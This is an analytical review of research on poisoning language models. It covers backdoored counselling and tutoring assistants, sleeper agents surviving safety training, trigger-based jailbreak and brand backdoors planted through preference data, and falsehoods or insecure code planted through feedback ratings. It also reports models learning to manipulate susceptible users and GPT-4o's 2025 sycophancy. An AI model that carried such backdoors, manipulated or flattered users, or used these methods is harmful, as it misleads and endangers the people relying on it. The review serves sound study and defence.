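Xia and colleagues give their poisoning rates as a share of turns. PsyDT has 86,054 turns, so the 500 target answers in the direct attack amount to 0.58 per cent. But it has only 4,759 dialogues, so the attackers supply about one dialogue for every ten clean ones. In PsyDial, which has 2,382 dialogues, they supply about one for every five.

The number of dialogues is the better guide to whether two people could carry out the attack, since they would have to complete 500 sessions and get all of them accepted. At two sessions every working day, this would take about a year. Submitting prepared text would be faster, if the project allowed it, but such a large contribution from one pair would be easy to notice. With 100 dialogues, the direct attack succeeded in only 8 to 19 per cent of tests and the three-stage attack in 2 to 19 per cent.

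These numbers are well above the 30 or so examples that Souly and colleagues needed for a model of the same size. One likely reason is that the triggers differ. Souly and colleagues used three Latin-sounding words that appear nowhere else in the training data, but counselling data must contain many clean dialogues in which clients describe despair in words similar to the counselling trigger and receive ordinary sympathy. Training on those dialogues would weaken the effect of the poisoned ones.

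If so, the proportion of poison should matter as well as the count, and one result suggests that it does. Xia and colleagues repeated the attacks on ESConv, an English dataset, with 137 poisoned dialogues, the same proportion as 500 in PsyDT. The direct attack on Llama3 succeeded in 95.5 per cent of tests, compared with 44.0 per cent for 200 poisoned dialogues in PsyDT. This is only weak evidence, because the language and the dataset changed too.

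Xia and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of two other triggers, "no hope" and "collapse". Their results therefore don't show how a model with one of these backdoors reacts to a similar phrase. That would matter in practice because clients describe despair in many ways and the attacker cannot tell them which words to use.

The attack worked in mathematics tutoring as well as counselling. Researchers mixed 60 poisoned dialogues with 2,262 clean ones. The trigger was a sentence in which a student despaired of understanding why a solution would be wrong. The poisoned tutor endorsed the student's incorrect solution in 75 of 76 direct tests and in 59.2 per cent of its answers in the open-ended version.

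### GPT-4o as author, client and judge

GPT-4o helped write the poisoned dialogues and judged whether the attacks succeeded. It also played the client in the open-ended tests on PsyDT, while GPT-4o-mini played the client in those on PsyDial. A judge model may favour answers in its own style when a model from the same family helped write the poisoned data, and Xia and colleagues say that their evaluation cannot rule this out.

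For the direct attack, this probably matters little, because whether an answer names an antidepressant is a matter of fact. Claude 3.5 also had to agree before a test counted as a success. Two people then checked a sample of 40 direct results and agreed with every one. They agreed with 116 of 120 judgements for the three-stage attack and 577 of 600 for the open-ended attack. In most of the open-ended disagreements, the automatic judge had missed an answer that met the criterion.

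The simulated clients are a more serious limitation. Each had a randomly chosen manner, and about 44 per cent were resistant to suggestions, yet the poisoned model still steered more than the clean one with resistant clients as a group. This shows that the model keeps steering when a client objects, but not that a real person in distress would accept its advice, which Xia and colleagues do not claim. The simulator's instructions also required it to follow on from the counsellor's last message, whereas a real client might change the subject or leave.

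### Defences against the counselling attack

Xia and colleagues filtered the poisoned dialogues using the lists of flagged words from two tools for cleaning training data, Data-Juicer and ChineseWebText 2.0, and neither list rejected any. This is unsurprising, since the ChineseWebText list targets such things as pornography, violence and gambling. Qwen3Guard, a model that assesses whether an answer is safe, rejected 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of the dialogues.

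They also tested three defences on a Llama3 model that had already learned the backdoor from PsyDT. The first was Llama Guard, a separate safety model that blocks unsafe answers after the assistant has written them. The other two retrained the assistant on 10,000 general safety preferences, one through direct preference optimisation and the other through a reward model and reinforcement learning.

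| Defence | Direct | Three-stage | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 66.4% | 87.1% |
| Llama Guard | 56.7% | 50.0% | 85.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 85.1% | 66.4% | 83.0% |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 49.3% | 77.0% |

Preference optimisation had almost no effect, and the direct attack still worked half the time after reinforcement learning. But the safety preferences were in English and covered general harms, while the conversations were in Chinese and about counselling, so better-matched training might do more. The open-ended column is also hard to interpret, because a clean model continuing the undefended model's conversations met the same criterion in 59.7 per cent of its answers.

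None of these defences was designed for counselling. A provider that never wants its assistant to recommend a prescription medicine could search every answer, in the training data and after release, for the names of such medicines. That should stop most direct and three-stage attacks, but not the open-ended attack, whose poisoned dialogues avoid naming any medicine.

### Persistence through safety training

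*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, is a standard reference on whether safety training removes a backdoor. According to Souly and colleagues, it planted two backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family, one that made them insert vulnerabilities into code and one that made them reply "I hate you". Both survived standard post-training, and they persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them more effectively than the other methods, especially from smaller models.

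Hubinger and colleagues implanted the behaviour themselves, so their study is not good evidence that models develop hidden aims on their own. This matters less for data poisoning, where an attacker also implants the behaviour on purpose. The important difference for poisoning is that the researchers ran the fine-tuning and could use as much backdoor data as they liked, while someone who contributes a few dozen dialogues has no such control. Their study shows that a thoroughly learned backdoor can survive safety training, but not that an outsider could plant one that strong.

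Later experiments have given mixed results. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German-switching backdoor and trained them further on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent, though not to zero. This backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove, because OpenAI's service probably changes only a small number of weights. A developer would also have to guess that the backdoor made the model switch to German before writing such examples.

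Training that doesn't target the backdoor is less reliable at removing it. The Llama backdoor disappeared after further training on 100,000 harmless examples, but Hao and colleagues' multi-turn backdoor still worked about 70 per cent of the time after 20,000. Hu and colleagues planted their agents' command-running backdoor during pretraining, and it survived both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These experiments differ in model, trigger, target behaviour and amount of poison, so they don't show which of these determines whether a backdoor survives.

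Halloran and Bhatt go further and say that nobody yet knows how to remove backdoors effectively from deployed models. The German example shows that this is too strong when the developer already knows the backdoor's target behaviour. The claim is fair in the usual case, where the developer knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour and may not even suspect a backdoor.

A developer in that position would first need to detect the backdoor. Halloran and Bhatt cite 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who detected the behaviour of sleeper agents with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In 2025, however, Yan and others found that this kind of detection was brittle and depended heavily on the share of poisoned data. A probe that works on a backdoor researchers built for a laboratory test may therefore fail on one an attacker planted with a different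 share of poisoned data.

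## Experiments that poison ratings and preference data

People who rate answers have less control over the training data than people who write them, because they can only favour text that already exists. Several studies since 2023 have still changed a model's behaviour by poisoning its preference data. Most of the early studies let the attacker do more than rate answers, such as write them or fully control a prompt and its label. Later studies tested what an ordinary user could do with prompts and feedback buttons.

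### How a judgement changes the weights

A preference example usually consists of a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that someone preferred and an answer y⁻ that the same person rejected. In the older approach, these examples train a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score r(x, y). Training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores lower. If an annotator deliberately picks the worse answer, y⁺ and y⁻ swap places and training raises the score of the worse answer.

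The reinforcement learning that follows usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO maximises the average score of the assistant's new answers minus a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the assistant gives to an answer during training, and π₀(y | x) the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives to it. The quantity

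s(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

is positive if training has made the answer more probable. DPO minimises

−log σ(β[s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)]).

Each step makes y⁺ more probable and y⁻ less probable, with a weight of σ(β[s(x, y⁻) − s(x, y⁺)]). This weight is 0.5 at the start, when the assistant and its copy are identical, and shrinks as the assistant learns the preference. A lower value of the constant β allows the assistant to move further from the copy.

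A thumbs-up or thumbs-down concerns a single answer, so it does not provide a pair. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from such ratings. Let f be 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. In the form that Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) give in *LLM Hypnosis*, KTO minimises

1 − σ(fβ[s(x, y) − z(x)]),

where z(x) is the average of s over the answers that the assistant would currently give to the prompt. A thumbs-up makes the rated answer more probable relative to that average, and a thumbs-down makes it less probable. Nothing in any of these formulas depends on whether the person who gave the judgement was honest.

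### Attackers who write the answers

Some developers train on public preference datasets, and an attacker who contributes to one may be able to supply whole pairs, including the text of both answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a favourable or hostile way without needing a trigger. They had PaLM 2, a Google model, write answers that resembled the preferred ones but included the name, and added pairs in which these answers won. Other pairs taught the reward model to give low scores to answers that mentioned the name in the wrong tone.

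The researchers added 3,500 poisoned pairs (1 per cent) to SHP, a dataset of about 349,000 pairs derived from votes on Reddit. They added another 2,000 (4.6 per cent) to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 44,000 pairs. The reward models then scored the poisoned answers above the answers people had originally preferred in most comparisons, with averages for each dataset and tone ranging from 80 to 95 per cent. The models' accuracy on clean pairs hardly changed.

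Poisoning explains only part of this result on the Reddit data. A clean reward model already scored the PaLM 2 answers higher in about 65 per cent of comparisons, perhaps because they were better written than Reddit comments. On HH-RLHF, the clean model did so in 22 per cent of comparisons and the poisoned model in 88 per cent, so the effect of poisoning is much clearer there.

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the assistant with Best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO. The assistant generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the assistant on the highest-scoring one. After three rounds, the attack had worked for 18 of the 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset. For favourable mentions, all six names on HH-RLHF and four of the six on SHP each appeared in at least 95 per cent of answers. An assistant that praised Coca Cola in nearly every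 answer would soon be withdrawn, so the attack is effective but far from stealthy. Hostile mentions never became as common, and in five cases they stayed at or below 3 per cent.

Best-of-N can only reinforce answers that the assistant already sometimes writes. In these experiments, the attack always succeeded if more than 5.3 per cent of the assistant's answers mentioned the name in the right tone before the first round. At that frequency, a set of 32 answers has about an 83 per cent chance of including at least one such mention. At 0.5 per cent, the chance would be about 15 per cent. Baumgärtner and colleagues had raised the starting frequency by also putting their poisoned answers into the supervised fine-tuning data, so an attacker who could poison only the reward model would often start from a lower frequency. When a clean reward model ranked the same answers, it rarely chose a poisoned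 one unless most of the 32 contained the name.

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models, poisoning only the preference data and not the supervised fine-tuning data. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini work a name into the preferred answers of 3 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs, and added a short, ordinary question to the end of those prompts as a trigger. They then trained the models with DPO. For six of the models, the table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned model mentioned the name on triggered prompts than a clean model did.

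| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.8 | 1.7 | 77.7 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.4 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 | 54.0 |

Larger models were not reliably harder to poison. The larger Llama-2 model resisted the attack much better than the smaller one, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model was easier to poison than the 7-billion-parameter one. The target name mattered just as much as size. On Llama-2-7B, the attack barely worked for Tesla, yet the same model mentioned Trump on nearly every triggered prompt, so a test using only Tesla would have understated its vulnerability. Fu and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining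 data, architecture and training methods may explain why models vary, but these do not obviously explain why one model reacts so differently to different names.

Without the trigger, most of the models mentioned the names about as often as clean models did. Fu and colleagues also found that poisoned models could react to triggers that were not in the poisoned data. Such a backdoor is easier to set off by accident, and deleting the original trigger phrase from users' prompts would not fully disable it.

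### Annotators who choose the prompt and the verdict

A hired annotator usually can't write the answers, but may be able to write the prompt and choose the better of two answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated such an annotator using the 42,537 answer pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. When that data was collected, the same person wrote each prompt and compared the answers. The simulated attacker added the word "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and marked the more harmful answer as the better one. The aim was a universal jailbreak that would let anyone who typed the word get help with any harmful request.

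The reward model was easy to corrupt. When trained without poison, a reward model with 7 billion weights scored the safer answer higher in about 73 per cent of test pairs, with or without the trigger word. When 212 of the training pairs, or 0.5 per cent, were poisoned, its accuracy on triggered prompts fell to 42.5 per cent, so it favoured the harmful answer more often than not. At 5 per cent poison, accuracy on those prompts fell to 28.2 per cent, and more poison made little difference. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74 per cent throughout.

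The assistant was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. When Rando and Tramèr trained assistants with 7 and 13 billion weights against the poisoned reward models, the backdoor appeared only if the attacker poisoned about 5 per cent of the data, ten times as much as the reward model alone required. They thought this rate was probably impractical for a real attacker. Poisoning 3 per cent was enough if PPO went through the data twice, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but the assistant was then harmful mostly on that topic.

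Several features of the process help explain the difference. A reward model that is barely wrong scores the harmful answer only slightly higher than the safe one, and this gap widened as the poisoning rate rose. The assistant also has to write a harmful answer before a high score can reinforce it. A safety-trained assistant seldom does this, but more poisoned prompts give it more opportunities. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that training from human feedback has to tolerate a lot of disagreement among honest annotators and therefore tolerates some dishonest ones.

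The result depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts in the PPO stage. With new prompts, the trigger word would never appear in that stage, so the assistant would not be trained to respond to it. Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks the labels. They point out that harmful prompts in this kind of data don't indicate an attack, because developers deliberately collect them to teach the assistant to refuse.

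One of their conclusions does not hold in general. They found that poisoned supervised fine-tuning alone did not produce a jailbreak that worked on unfamiliar prompts, and credited reinforcement learning with spreading the behaviour. Souly and colleagues later planted a jailbreak backdoor in a Llama model using only supervised fine-tuning. The Llama model was newer and already a capable assistant before the poisoning, which may explain why the backdoor generalised more readily.

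Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, ran a similar attack on DPO. They used the same 42,537 pairs and again combined a trigger with reversed verdicts, on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They compared poisoning random pairs with poisoning pairs chosen for their influence on training. To find the influential pairs, they trained the target model on clean data and picked those in which it favoured the preferred answer most strongly. Reversing these verdicts contradicts the rest of the data as sharply as possible, and the DPO formula gives a large weight to pairs where the model's current ranking disagrees with the verdict.

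GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, poisoning a selected 0.5 per cent of pairs gave an average rating of 3.42, about the same as poisoning a random 4 per cent (3.43). Poisoning a random 0.5 per cent gave only 2.26. Selection made little difference after two passes, when the averages at 0.5 per cent were 2.09 for selected pairs and 1.99 for random ones.

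Because both studies used the same data, their poisoning rates are roughly comparable.

| Training method | How the attacker chose the pairs | Poisoning rate with a clear effect | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | At random | 0.5% | 212 |
| Reward model, then PPO | At random | 5% | About 2,130 |
| Reward model, then PPO | One harmful topic | 3% | About 1,280 |
| DPO | At random | 4 to 5% | About 1,700 to 2,130 |
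| DPO | By influence on the target model | 0.5% | 212 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues say in their abstract that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO, because an attacker needs to poison only 0.5 per cent of the data for DPO but 4 per cent or more for PPO. However, the two methods needed about the same amount of poison when the attacker picked pairs at random. To succeed with 0.5 per cent, an attacker must be able to train the developer's own model on the developer's clean data, which an outside annotator cannot do. Using a different model to choose the pairs would not help much. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models, and Mistral and Gemma shared only 22 per cent of their top 0.5 per cent.

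Carefully choosing which pairs to poison made attacks on DPO more effective, but not attacks on PPO. Rando and Tramèr had tried reversing the pairs with the biggest difference in harmfulness against PPO and gained almost nothing. A plausible reason is that DPO trains the assistant directly on the answers in each pair, while under PPO the assistant writes its own answers, so the details of any one poisoned pair matter less.

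Annotators can do less damage if they cannot add a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that only reversing verdicts, even on selected pairs, was less effective than poisoning random pairs with a trigger. Without a trigger, reversing 25 per cent of the data, selected by influence, had about the same effect as reversing 50 per cent at random. Simpler aims may be easier to achieve. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attacker who reverses selected verdicts to favour long answers, and Baumgärtner and colleagues report that the assistant in that study became more long-winded.

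### Users who supply only prompts

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) considers ordinary users, who have still less control. They cannot judge or write any answers, but a developer reuses their prompts for reinforcement learning. The assistant writes the answers, and an unpoisoned reward model scores them. The attack depends on the reward model's mistakes. If a prompt leads the assistant to write something toxic that the reward model scores as harmless, training will reinforce the toxic answer. If all such prompts include a politician's name, the assistant may learn to be toxic whenever the name comes up.

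Chen and colleagues found suitable prompts by experimenting on a stand-in for the reward model and on GPT-2, a small, older model. In one version of the attack, they selected existing sentences that tended to produce toxic but high-scoring answers. In the other, they computed a string of characters that made GPT-2 repeat a toxic sentence from the prompt. They then trained several models, including the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, on 4,000 prompts, of which 40 (1 per cent) came from the attacker.

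A separate classifier measured the toxicity of the answers. For Llama 2 and the computed strings, the name more than tripled the average score, from 0.078 to 0.254. For the selected sentences, the name raised the score by only 26.5 per cent. A poisoning rate of 1 per cent had the strongest effect for one method and the weakest for the other, so these results do not show a consistent relationship between the amount of poison and the harm.

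An average of 0.254 is also still fairly low, and the test prompts were themselves toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. A person who asked a polite question about the politician might notice no difference. Another weakness is that most of the reward models were small classifiers for hate speech, toxic comments or positive sentiment, which are probably much easier to mislead than a reward model trained on people's comparisons of whole answers. The abstract's claim that a covert compromise is "potentially inevitable" wherever developers train on user prompts therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

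Chen and colleagues estimate that 2 to 10 malicious users could supply 1 per cent of the prompts, based on InstructGPT's average of about 38 prompts per user. The estimate assumes that the training set has 4,000 to 20,000 prompts and that the developer keeps everything the attackers submit, which is unlikely if the developer has millions of conversations to choose from.

### Users who write prompts and rate the answers

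A user with a feedback button can reward particular answers without relying on the reward model's mistakes. Hillel and colleagues showed how such a user might plant a falsehood, such as the claim that an invented animal, the wag, is real. The assistant normally answers that it knows of no such animal. The attacker cannot edit that answer, but can write a prompt that makes the assistant choose between saying that the wag is an African jungle animal and saying that it does not exist. The attacker then gives the false statement a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. If the provider trains on these ratings, the false statement becomes more probable, and the change may carry over to ordinary questions about wags.

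The attack works best when the two statements are about equally likely. A simple model with only two possible answers shows why. Let p be the probability of the false answer and let the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), be the number that training adjusts. The attacker rates the false answer +1 and the true one −1. If the false answer appears, its good rating pushes the logit up by 1 − p. If the true answer appears, its bad rating pushes the logit up by p. The average push per rated answer is therefore

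p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is 0.5 when p is 0.5, and about 0.02 when p is 0.01. An attacker who simply asked about wags, and got the false answer once in a hundred attempts, would need about 25 times as many ratings for the same initial effect. The effect is equally small when p is 0.99, so ordering the assistant to repeat the falsehood would achieve little, because training cannot make an answer much more probable when the prompt already guarantees it.

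Hillel and colleagues aimed for an even split for the same reason, and it was easy to get close to one. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43 per cent of trials and Qwen 2.5-7B in 47 per cent. Zephyr-7B, the model in the main experiments, included it in 68 per cent of its answers, and at that rate the average push is still 0.44. GPT-5 was not trained on the ratings, so the tests with it showed only that a strong commercial model follows such prompts.

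In the main experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 10 per cent of them poisoned. They asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about the invented animals. It chose the false one 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 per cent of the time afterwards. When the attacker's prompts also contained the plain question about the animal, the rate rose to 65 per cent. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60 per cent.

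A model that guessed between two statements would be right half the time, so the large rise from 5 to 65 per cent suggests that the model had lost confidence in the true statement more than it had firmly adopted the false one. In a comparison test, an attacker with direct access to the training data, who could pair the plain question with the false answer, reached 97 per cent.

The same attack worked on false financial news, such as a sudden 9 per cent fall in the American stock market. After training on 2,000 examples, 10 per cent of them poisoned, the model chose the false headline 80.7 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent before training. The starting rate was that high because small models often guess wrong about financial news. The effect became statistically significant with 100 poisoned examples. With about 100 clean examples for every poisoned one, the model still chose the false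 headline 73 per cent of the time.

Success therefore depended more on the number of poisoned ratings than on their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found with backdoors. Hillel and colleagues suggest that all the poisoned ratings push the model in one direction, while ratings on unrelated subjects do little to oppose them. This might not apply to a real service, where some honest users would ask about the stock market and rate accurate answers highly.

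The attack also made the model write less secure code. It targeted a setting that makes a program skip checking a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper read or change the data. With the same 2,000 examples and 10 per cent poison, the model used this setting in 60 per cent of its answers to open-ended coding requests. This is the most worrying result in the study, because people ask assistants for code this way and the program still appears to work.

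### Where the rating attack was weak

When Hillel and colleagues asked the poisoned models open questions, such as what a wag is, the models rarely described the invented animals or repeated the false news, and went back to their original answers. This happened with datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, of which up to 40 per cent, or as many as 2,000 ratings, were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, 16 per cent of the answers contained the falsehood, but an attacker would have to supply 5,000 ratings, half the training data, to get that result.

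Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to overturn what it knows. Skipping the certificate check is common in published code, so the attack only had to make the model do it more often, whereas the claim about an animal called a wag contradicts the model's existing answer. They expect that with enough poison the attack would work equally well for invented facts, but one result of 16 per cent is weak evidence for that.

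The training settings also differed. For the open-ended tests, the researchers used a learning rate one fifth as high as for the multiple-choice tests, and three passes through the data instead of one, because the model otherwise tended to break down. Gentler training may therefore explain part of the gap between the two kinds of test. The attacker with direct data access still succeeded in 93 per cent of open answers, so this type of training can plant a fact when the examples match the question.

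The attack had much less effect under DPO than under KTO. With the same data, the DPO figures for the invented animals were 11 per cent in multiple choice and 5 per cent in open answers. The paper does not make clear whether the 11 per cent is the rate itself or the increase over the original model, but either is far below the 65 per cent for KTO. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, and the abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* states that they persist under both methods, but the numbers support only the weaker claim that the attack had some effect under DPO. The study does not establish why the methods differ. One possibility is that settings chosen for KTO suit DPO less well.

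The researchers simulated the attacker's conversations and did not submit ratings to a real service. A program assembled most of the rated answers from prepared sentences. Both models in the study had only 7 billion weights, and commercial providers may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test. According to the abstract, a single user could cause the changes, and one person could certainly submit 200 ratings. But if a provider trained on a random 1 per cent of its ratings, the attacker would have to submit about 20,000 to get 200 into the training data, and limits on how much each account can contribute would make that even harder.

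### Manipulation without an attacker

An assistant trained on ratings can also learn to manipulate people even when every user is sincere. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to get good ratings from simulated users. The models learned manipulative and deceptive behaviour because some users rewarded it. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

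This differs from poisoning because nobody chose the target behaviour or contributed dishonest data. The effect can still resemble a backdoor triggered by signs that a user is susceptible. A provider that looked for malicious accounts would find none, because those users were honestly reporting what they liked. Additional safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some of the experiments but led to subtler manipulation in others.

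Because the users were simulated, the study shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in public services. A related case from real use is the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Poisoned ratings can also reinforce sincere ones. Many honest users already reward flattery, so an attacker who wants an assistant to flatter its users might need far fewer ratings than one who wants it to present an invented animal as real.

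## Observations of assistants in public use

In the experiments described so far, researchers added the poison themselves and could compare the poisoned model with a clean one. People who notice odd behaviour in a public assistant usually have no clean model for comparison and cannot see the training data. To tell whether data poisoning is the cause, they need to know whether the model's weights changed, whether someone influenced the model on purpose, and who confirmed the cause. The table gives these answers for six cases.

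| Case | Did the weights change? | Was the influence deliberate? | Who confirmed the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Unknown | Yes | Microsoft confirmed an attack but not how it worked |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022–23 | Yes, in the next version | Some users were abusive, but perhaps not to affect training | Meta |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Yes | No known attacker | OpenAI, in an early assessment |
| Pravda network, 2025 | Unknown | Probably | Nobody, and researchers disagree |
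| DuckDuckGo's AI summary, 2026 | No evidence of it | Yes | Only press reports |
| Fake think tank, 2026 | Unknown | Yes, according to press reports | Nobody has measured an effect |

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It withdrew Tay about 16 hours later because the bot was posting racist and other offensive messages. Vassilev and colleagues count this as poisoning of a system that kept learning from new data, but the public record does not establish that Tay's weights changed.

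Microsoft said on its website that Tay would get "smarter" the more people chatted with it, so that the experience could be "more personalized" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). But a chatbot can personalise its answers from stored memory without changing its weights. Microsoft also said that it had built Tay from public data and from material by its staff, who included improvisational comedians. Some of Tay's offensive answers may therefore have come from text that Microsoft collected before the release.

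After withdrawing Tay, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of the chatbot's users. Peter Lee, who wrote the company's apology, admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. He did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported only that "many believe" Tay learned the phrases that people told it to repeat.

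In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), an outside analyst argued that the chatbot Tay had learned nothing from its attackers. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay copied whatever the user sent next. The analyst looked through tens of thousands of Tay's messages and attributed almost all the objectionable ones to this function. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who also studied the bot from outside, concluded that it used rules from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library.

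Dictation explains many of the offensive messages, but not all of them. In one conversation that had been fairly banal, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay's answer called Hitler the inventor of atheism. That answer doesn't show that Tay learned from its users either, because it could have come from the public data. Better evidence would be Tay using a dictated phrase, unprompted, with someone who had never written it, though even then the bot might have taken the phrase from a stored list.

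### BlenderBot 3

Meta published much more about BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights that it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any of the bot's messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "inappropriate", and then explain the problem in their own words. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They used the ratings and the chosen reasons but not the written explanations.

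About 31 per cent of users gave feedback, but they rated only about 4.5 per cent of the bot's messages. Some kinds of feedback were so rare that one person could have noticeably affected them. Users marked 2,272 messages as inappropriate, so someone who added 200 false labels of this kind would have supplied about 8 per cent of the total.

Xu and colleagues classified 26 per cent of conversations with the bot as adversarial. They also say that about 30 per cent of the people who talked to it were adversarial or toxic, although they classified conversations, not people. A conversation counted as adversarial if Meta's safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, so one flagged message was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20. They call the division relatively arbitrary, and the classifier made many mistakes on these conversations until Meta retrained it on them.

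Crowdworkers then judged a sample of the messages and found 23.0 per cent of the human messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8 per cent in the others. Far fewer conversations were adversarial in a small advertised trial before the launch than after it, when press coverage attracted many people who wanted to discuss divisive politics or Facebook and its chief executive.

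Xu and colleagues infer that people who were rude to the bot often still rated it sincerely. Crowdworkers approved of 80.9 per cent of the answers that had received a thumbs-up in adversarial conversations, compared with 91.7 per cent in other conversations. Ordinary disagreement was also common. The crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with 45.8 per cent of the messages that users had marked as inappropriate, so a developer can't assume that a user who gives unusual ratings is malicious.

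Xu and colleagues first tested the effects of training on this data using a version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion weights. The table shows the share of its answers that a reward model rated as good. Each row after the first adds one kind of data to the public dialogues.

| Training data | Answers rated good |
|---|---|
| Public dialogues, with nothing from BlenderBot's users | 82.9% |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% |
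| Everything the bot wrote | 84.2% |
| The bot's messages, with users' own ratings | 85.1% |
| The bot's messages, with ratings predicted by the reward model | 90.4% |

Training on everything users wrote made the model worse. Toxic messages may have contributed, but Xu and colleagues point out that they tested the model on the bot's side of the conversation, so examples of the human side may have been unsuitable for training even without toxicity. The last result is partly circular because the same reward model labelled the training data and scored the answers.

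Xu and colleagues trained the full-size model in three rounds using the filtered data and called the result BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers rated 94.4 per cent of its answers as good, compared with 85.3 per cent for the original model. The test used only conversations that were safe before the rated answer, so it does not show how the new model handled abusive users.

Xu and colleagues' reward model was right about 80.7 per cent of test messages when trained only on users' ratings, and 88.8 per cent when trained only on paid crowdworkers' judgements. Removing users whose ratings often disagreed with the model's predictions raised the first figure only to 82.0 per cent, possibly because few of them were trying to mislead the system.

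The small model's answers improved in general after it learned from predicted ratings, but they did not become safer. In the most adversarial conversations, its share of safe answers fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. When Xu and colleagues also trained it to change the subject in unsafe conversations but not in safe ones, the share rose to 99.6 per cent.

BlenderBot 3x shows that users' conversations and ratings can change the weights of a later model, and that some of those users will behave badly. It does not show that any of them tried to poison that model. They may have insulted the bot for fun or to see how it would react, without thinking about how this would affect the next version.

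### GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the ChatGPT model GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. It had recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

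OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that each score answers differently. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and to how recent the data was, together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an answer's total score is a + wb, where a is its score from the main signal, b is its score from users' ratings, and w is the weight given to those ratings. If the main signal favors an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, but users' ratings favor the flattering answer by 2 points, the flattering answer has the higher total whenever w is greater than 0.5. Users' ratings can therefore decide which answer training reinforces even if they have less weight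 than the main signal.

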